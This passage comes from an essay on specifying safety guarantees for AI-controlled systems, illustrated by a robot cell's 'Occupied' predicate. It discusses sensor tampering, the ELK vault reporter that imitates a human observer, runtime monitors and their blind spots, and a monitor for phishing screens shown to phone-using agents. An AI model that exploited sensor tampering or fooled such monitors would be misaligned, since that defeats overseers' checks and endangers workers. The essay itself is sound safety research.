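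Later philosophers who base meaning on causes or information face the same difficulty. Fred Dretske proposed in his early work that a symbol means whatever it carried information about while the user was learning it. That doesn't help if everyone wore a vest in the training footage, because the output then carried information about both people and vests. Jerry Fodor proposed that wrong causes depend on right ones. A horse on a dark night can make somebody think "cow", but only because cows do, and cows would still do so if horses didn't. This test seems to give the wrong answer for the pressure mat, namely that the signal means weight. People and crates both trigger the mat because they are heavy, so both connections depend on the one between weight and the signal.

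A more extreme case is a brain in a vat whose experiences have all come from a computer. Lewis explains how, on a causal theory, the brain's thought "I am in Vienna" may be true, because its word "Vienna" refers to whatever causes its thoughts about Vienna, which is part of the computer's program. Engineers often train robot controllers in simulation. By the same reasoning, such a controller's "occupied" would at first refer to a value in the simulator's memory, and moving the controller to a factory wouldn't obviously change that.

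None of these philosophers was writing about sensor tampering, but tampering acts on exactly the links between which they have to choose. In this table, a technician is in the cell in every row, and each column after the first is a candidate for what "occupied" refers to:

| What interferes | Somebody is in the cell | Light from her reaches the lens | Her picture reaches the classifier | The output is "occupied" |
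|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A photograph of the empty cell covers the lens | yes | no | no | no |
| Old footage replaces the signal in the cable | yes | yes | no | no |
| She wears a grey coat, and the classifier responds to vests | yes | yes | yes | no |

When nothing interferes, the four candidates agree, so ordinary operation gives no reason to prefer one to another. Each interference breaks the chain at one point, and the candidates before the break then disagree with those after it. Anyone who wants the arm to run with people inside, or any system that benefits from this, has to cause such a break, because the output must be "empty" while the first candidate still holds. In the diamond vault, a reporter that answers as a human observer would is an example, because it follows the footage and not the diamond.

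The causal chain also extends back beyond the technician. If she enters the cell when a bell rings at the start of each shift, "the bell has rung" also predicts the output. Engineers can rule out this interpretation by ringing the bell while she stays outside.

A second sensor of a different kind reduces the number of candidates. Light from the technician reaches the camera and her weight reaches the mat by separate routes, and she is the nearest cause the two routes share. If a device outputs "occupied" whenever either sensor responds, then light on the lens is no longer a good candidate, because the device also responds in the dark. "Light on the lens or weight on the mat" still fits, but Lewis could object that this is a makeshift combination and less eligible than a person. The indeterminacy remains, but it is harder to exploit, since somebody would need to cover the lens and also lay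 a pallet over the mat, and engineers can look for both interventions.

### Meanings inherited from text

Haukioja (2017) observed that Putnam's argument, though still one of three central arguments about indeterminate reference, had been out of fashion in philosophy for 15 to 20 years. Language models have since revived the related question of how a machine's symbols can refer to anything. That question matters for specifications because the options Dalrymple and colleagues list include, at Level 2, natural language that an AI interprets. For example, when a language model processes the rule "nobody may be in the cell while the arm is moving", does "nobody" refer to people?

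*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) traces the debate over grounding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning connects the form of language to something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and that a system trained only on form would lack that connection. Mandelkern and Linzen replied in 2024 that the text isn't mere form, because people have used its words to refer to things for centuries. Koch developed this into the claim that language models inherit the reference of names from their training text, much as people who never met Napoleon can refer to him because others passed on the name.

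In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière start from the fact that language models calculate with lists of numbers, or *vectors*, instead of the written symbols of earlier AI. They separate what a representation refers to from other questions, such as whether it is linked to sensation or whether two speakers understand each other. According to Rhee, they argue that reference doesn't require direct contact with the world and that relations between words aren't enough to establish it. They require that a model's internal states carry information about the world through suitable causal relations, and that a history of selection has given those states the function of carrying it.

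Rhee accepts much of this but thinks the idea of a word "hooking onto" an object is too simple. We rely on a whole pattern of behaviour to judge that someone is referring to Paris. For example, they can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, and come back to the subject later. He argues that training turns the traces of such patterns in text into stable numerical relations inside a model, and that the model may then have a derivative kind of reference. Researchers have found features inside models that correspond to particular people and places, but Rhee calls this evidence indirect and doesn't claim that models refer as people do.

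Even if the defenders of language models are right that the models' words refer to things in the world, a specification also needs the model to recognize those things. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because people who know the difference fix what the word refers to. But she couldn't reliably protect elms from loggers, because she wouldn't know which trees were elms. Similarly, a language model's word "person" might refer to people thanks to centuries of human use, while the model fails to apply it to a man half hidden behind a bus. Inherited reference explains why this would be a mistake about people and not a correct statement about something else, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

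The condition about function is more useful because it suggests an answer to the problem of the causal chain. The factory bought the mat to detect people, so that is its function, and a bridged mat that signals "empty" has failed to perform it. We don't have to treat the signal as an accurate report about an electrical circuit. Engineers also train a classifier for a purpose, which gives them a standard for what counts as an error. But a specification that *defines* Occupied by the classifier's output leaves that purpose out of the definition.

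A history of selection may also fail to determine the function, because training labels can fit both of the vault's reporters equally well. As with Dretske's learning period, the history can determine it only if it includes cases where the two reporters differ.

### Moving the error into the specification

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build world models and explicitly uses the language of relocation. A language model writes the rules of a simulated world as a program. The program is accepted if it runs in a protected environment without breaking conditions that people declared in advance, such as that a queue never has a negative length. A second model may also criticise the program. The resulting world consists only of a record of named quantities, without pictures or sounds.

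They argue for code because a network with a small chance of error at each step will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long run, whereas a correct program makes none. In three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps each, while a language model that predicted one step at a time completed none.

In an ordinary simulator, there is a gap between the model that an agent plans with and the environment in which it acts. Schwoebel and colleagues write that a verified program "does not so much remove that gap as relocate it". If the program matches the declared rules, any remaining error lies in the specification or in *perception*, the step that turns raw observations into the named quantities. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint about proofs that rely on world models, except that here the people who built the system say it themselves.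 (Several of them, including the lead author, work for Quome, the company behind the framework that they used.)

However, they relocate error, which is different from indeterminacy. When a rule about queues is false, there is a fact it gets wrong, and someone who knows the hospital or the warehouse can correct it. Moving an error can also be worthwhile, because people can read a page of declared rules but not the weights of a network, so a mistake is easier to find in the rules than in a learned simulator. The empirical view describes this better.

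Perception, by contrast, brings the indeterminacy back. If the record for the robot cell contains a quantity called *occupied*, the program can update it perfectly forever without anything connecting it to a person. A camera and a classifier have to supply its value, which raises the question of which link in the chain they track. Schwoebel and colleagues leave perception to separate work and limit their claims to worlds that people can describe in symbols.

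The relocation is also only as complete as the checks on the program. A "verified" program has satisfied the declared conditions and passed its test cases, which does not prove that it follows the true rules. When a small language model with three billion parameters wrote the programs, every program passed the checks, but none was correct in every branch.

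## Do the two views call for different safeguards?

A simulated world can pass every check and still be wrong in some branch, so engineers want safeguards that work even if part of the model is false. On the empirical view, the factory needs wide safety margins and a way to detect data that contradict the model. On the relocation view, it also needs a safeguard in case Occupied doesn't mean what the people who wrote the rule intended.

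### Models that leave room for error

A model is a *sound overapproximation* of a system if everything the system can do happens in some run of the model. The model may also have runs that the system could never produce. Since a proof covers every run of the model, it covers everything the system can do.

The modellers could claim only that the arm stops within one second of a power cut, rather than within 0.2 seconds. This stays true after the mechanic fits the heavier gripper and the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop. But the old proof fails under the weaker claim, because somebody can cross the last metre in 0.5 seconds. At that speed a person covers two metres in a second, so the mat has to extend two metres from the cell, and the arm then stops for people who are only walking past.

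People are harder to model than robot arms. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest making it *nondeterministic*. Such a model lists what may happen next without giving probabilities, and the verifier has to check the policy against each possibility. The robot cell's model already does this by allowing technicians to walk in at any moment. If it instead gave a 20 per cent chance of somebody being in the cell, the proof would depend on that figure.

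Soundness can be stated exactly. Let $F(x)$ be the set of states that can really follow a state $x$, let $\alpha(x)$ be the model's description of $x$, and let $G(a)$ be the set of descriptions that the model allows after description $a$. Leaving probabilities aside, the model is sound if

$$x' \in F(x) \implies \alpha(x') \in G(\alpha(x))$$

for all real states $x$ and $x'$. If no run of the model reaches a description marked "dangerous", then the real system never reaches a state with such a description.

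The condition treats $\alpha$ as given. Suppose $\alpha$ assigns *occ* = 0 when a technician is crawling along the conveyor belt, because the modeller thought only of people on the floor. The model lets the arm move when *occ* = 0, the arm moves, and every real step matches a step in the model. The overapproximation is therefore sound, but the technician still gets hurt. So wide margins protect against mis-modelling but not against an unintended interpretation.

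They protect against tampering only if the modellers thought of it. The modellers could let the variable $b$, which records whether a wire bridges the mat's contacts, change at any moment. The signal "empty" would then carry no information, and the verifier could approve only an arm that never moves. Before the arm can do any work, engineers need a separate reason to believe that $b$ stays at 0, such as a tamper-evident sensor.

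### Are useful overapproximations feasible?

Ammann defends the approach by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, nobody can predict how often a patient with a certain virus will cough. But she argues that showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science behind them, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

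Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative for the problems that matter. The model "anything may happen next" is sound for every possible world, but it would hardly ever let a verifier approve an action. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a commenter made a similar point about software. Unless a model can distinguish safe code from code with a *zero-day* (a flaw its developers don't yet know about), a cautious verifier will never let any code run. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said he would rather researchers did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

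The robot cell is a favourable case because two numbers, a walking speed and a stopping time, are enough to limit the danger. Nobody has found comparable numbers for the effects of advice on the people who receive it. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about how many valuable tasks are like the robot cell, which is an empirical question. Neither bases their argument on unintended interpretations.

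### What an error rate covers

If engineers can't make a model sound, they may still be able to limit how often it is wrong. If a model that has been right so far goes wrong at each step with probability at most $\epsilon$, then a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, it is about 37 per cent. If each step lasts a millisecond, 1,000 steps cover one second of work. A 99 per cent guarantee for that second requires an error rate of about one in 100,000, and the same guarantee for an eight-hour shift requires about one in 2.9 billion.

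The words "provided the model has been right so far" matter because, if we know only that each step has an error probability of 0.001, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps could then be 100 per cent. Errors that occur together are less of a problem for the bound. For example, if there is one chance in 1,000 that the modellers wrote down the wrong stopping time, and nothing else can go wrong, the model is right for the whole run with probability 0.999.

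Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode if it isn't approved again. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but ten runs of 100 steps have the same combined bound as one run of 1,000. The safety benefit comes from correcting the model with what engineers learn between runs.

The rate $\epsilon$ measures false predictions. If the modeller misread Occupied, all her predictions may still be correct, in which case $\epsilon$ is 0 and the bound is 100 per cent however long the arm runs. She could count the misreading as an error by comparing her variable with the intended meaning, but she would have to know that meaning to do so.

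### Watching for surprises

A *runtime monitor* compares the model's predictions with sensor readings while the system is running. If the two disagree, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup system. A self-driving car in traffic can't simply switch itself off, so its backup has to bring it to a safe stop. In the robot cell, a monitor would detect that the arm was still turning 0.3 seconds after a power cut, although the model allows only 0.2. With luck, it would detect this at a routine stop, when nobody was nearby.

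Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitors are an excellent idea but says they would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee". But a proof is only as reliable as its axioms, so a monitor that tests some of them while the system runs is still useful.

A monitor can miss a bridged mat, because the model allows the observation "empty". A nondeterministic model makes this worse. Suppose somebody enters the cell in 99 hours out of 100, and the hours are independent. The probability of eight hours without a visitor is then $10^{-16}$, so a monitor with a probabilistic model would raise the alarm. A nondeterministic model allows any pattern of visits, including none, so a monitor that used it would not raise the alarm. Engineers may therefore want a nondeterministic model for the proof and a probabilistic one for the monitor.

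Using two models creates the risk that they define the same term differently. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that the perception system, planner, simulator, monitor and written safety case may each encode a different interpretation of acceptable risk or of the system's operating limits. If the monitor's definition of Occupied includes people on the belt and the proof's does not, the monitor may be correcting the proof's mistake without anyone noticing. Anyone who later removes the monitor as unnecessary would then remove that protection too.

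A monitor can also check whether an observation makes sense as the result of a particular action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, 2026) built one for AI agents that operate phone apps and web pages. A login screen is normal after a tap on "Sign in", but the same screen after a tap on "View order" suggests that somebody is trying to steal a password. Their monitor uses the current screen and the action to predict a numerical representation of the next screen, then measures how far the real screen's representation differs from the prediction. They trained it on about 1.85 million real transitions, without any examples of attacks.

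The test contained 222 login screens and similar requests for credentials. Each appeared once after an action that should lead to it and once after an action that should not, with every pixel the same. A detector that examines only the resulting screen must therefore score 0.5, the same as guessing. The monitor scored 0.987, ranked 219 of the 222 pairs correctly and took 17 milliseconds per decision. Two systems that draw the expected screen and need another AI model to compare it with the real one scored 0.885 and 0.870 and took more than a minute and a half. Three people averaged 0.958 on a sample of 40 cases.

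Zhang and colleagues made these attacks artificially, by inserting screens from unrelated sessions. A fake login page that appeared after a tap on "Sign in" would match the monitor's prediction, so the monitor would have no basis for flagging it. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't measured how hard it would be for an attacker to forge a screen that matches the monitor's prediction.

A harmless pop-up message can be as unexpected as an attack. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with harmless surprises, the size of the surprise scored only 0.513, barely better than guessing. A small classifier that used the direction of the difference between the two representations scored 0.953, but it had to learn from labelled examples. They remark that a verifier which needs a second model as judge "has not removed the problem, only moved it". This is partly true of their own harm classifier,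 because the monitor can detect surprises without a definition of "harmful" but relies on a learned predicate to decide which of them matter.

A monitor can catch a badly trained classifier if it has a second source of evidence. When the visitor in the grey coat steps on the mat, the mat signals "occupied" while the camera's classifier outputs "empty". If the model predicts that the two will agree, the monitor would flag the conflict. The technician on the conveyor belt doesn't touch the mat, so in a cell without a camera, every reading matches the model's predictions and the monitor has nothing to flag.

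A monitor may also raise the alarm too late to prevent the first accident. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot, trained in a warehouse's main corridor, that finds a promising shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data included no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has better data. One existing method keeps every model that is consistent with the data and changes the policy only if it can certify that the change is an improvement under all of them. Delgrange notes that this method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general environments.

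### Several meanings at once

Engineers can treat uncertainty about a word in the same way, by requiring the rule to hold under several interpretations. Suppose three colleagues each propose a definition of Occupied, and the arm may move only if none of the definitions applies:

| Situation | More than 20 kg on the mat | Human outline on camera | Body heat on a thermal camera | Arm may move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
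| Technician standing in the cell | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Technician crawling along the belt | no | yes | yes | no |
| Heavy crate on the floor | yes | no | no | no |
| Child asleep in an insulated crate on the belt | no | no | no | **yes** |

If each of the three definitions rules out 10 per cent of states, the arm must stand still in 10 to 30 per cent of all states. The share is 10 per cent if the definitions all rule out the same states, 30 per cent if they never overlap, and about 27 per cent if they overlap only by chance.

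If one of the three is the intended definition, the arm is safe, because it never moves when that definition applies. If the intended definition is missing from the list, this argument fails. The arm might still be safe if every state in which somebody is really inside falls under at least one definition on the list, but the child in the crate shows that this is not guaranteed.

Engineers could avoid choosing a list by including every interpretation that fits the data. The factory's log marked 4,000 of 1,048,576 combinations of features as occupied or not. Each unmarked combination counts as occupied under some of the interpretations that fit, so the arm could move only in combinations that the supervisor had marked as unoccupied. These are less than 0.4 per cent of the total, but they may account for nearly all of the arm's working day. A supporter of the empirical view would also recommend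 the resulting rule, "stop in any situation that nobody has checked". The rule still fails if the child's crate has the same 20 features as an ordinary crate, because the two would look identical in the log.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a *distribution* over specifications, which gives each candidate a probability. Suppose the thermal definition has a probability of 2 per cent, and the arm may move if the probability that it is breaking the rule is at most 1 per cent. The arm has to stop in states that are occupied only under the thermal definition. If somebody lowers that definition's probability to half a per cent, the arm may move in those states. Unlike random sensor errors, this uncertainty doesn't average out over time. If the thermal definition is correct, the arm breaks the rule every time it moves in such a state.

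Finding out which definition people intended takes less work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. A program could search for a state that is occupied under one definition but not another, such as the technician on the belt, and ask the people who wrote the rule about it. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so three candidates need at most two questions. This is the most direct safeguard discussed here against an unintended interpretation, but it reveals only disagreements between definitions that somebody has already proposed.

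Human auditors can add definitions to the list. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so the auditors can spend their time on the axioms and the specification. They can see that a written definition mentions only the floor and ask about the belt, whereas with a learned predicate they can only judge examples.

Sometimes a broader predicate makes the difficult one unnecessary. The rule could stop the arm whenever the cell contains anything except listed parts and empty crates, which avoids having to define a person. This condition overapproximates Occupied. It would protect the child if workers open and check every crate before listing it, but a forgotten broom would also stop production.

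### Bengio's readable variables

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants learned models to have variables that people can read and audit. His proposed *Scientist AI* would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argued that Scientist AI's theories would tend to be understandable, because it would favour compact theories that predict well and would express them as causal models with few links. Auditors could then read the theories, but a compact theory can still have the wrong labels. For example, a theory of driving that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" throughout is about as short as the correct one.

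In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio discussed the problem of the diamond in the vault. People normally can't ask a model about a variable unless it was trained on examples of that variable, and hidden causes have no examples. He proposes having the system express hidden causes in natural language.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a formal design, in which a *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a step called *contextualization* marks direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts, and everything else only as something that someone said. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives the example of a forecast that global temperatures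 will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would record who made the forecast and in what context, and the Predictor would have to estimate how likely it is to be true.

In the factory, a foreman's note that the cell was empty at 10:04 would become "the foreman wrote that the cell was empty at 10:04". A second variable, "the cell was empty at 10:04", would have to help explain the note, and it could also explain the mat's signal and the camera's picture. Bengio and colleagues require such a variable for every claim to keep the Predictor from merely learning what people would say, as the vault's human simulator does.

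Much depends on what counts as a measurement. If the data contain "the mat's signal read 'empty'", the Predictor can explain the reading by a bridged contact. But if somebody treated the mat as a reliable detector of people and recorded "the cell was empty", the result of tampering enters the training data as an established fact. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't yet have a complete algorithm for it.

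They also accept that a variable's meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, because its English name doesn't settle it. They assume meaning can be inferred this way even in areas with few direct measurements, but say the assumption needs testing. They claim only a partial solution to the vault problem, because a network might contain beliefs it can't express in words. Their safety argument concerns the best estimate the data support, so whether the data are good enough to reveal a particular hazard is a separate question.

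The design resembles a specification with many weighted interpretations. The Predictor approximates a probability distribution over causal models, and its prior strongly favors short ones. Bengio and colleagues require at least one candidate model to be correct, much as the engineers' list had to include the intended definition of Occupied. Suppose the factory's records fit two readings of the same statement: "a person is in the cell" and "the mat's signal reads 'occupied'". If both readings keep substantial weight, the Predictor's predictions will be uncertain in the states where the readings differ. A *guardrail*, which blocks an action if the predicted increase in the risk of harm is above a threshold, would then keep the arm still. But the reading about the signal probably has a much shorter description. If it therefore gets nearly all the weight, the predicted risk could fall below the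 threshold, and the arm would move.
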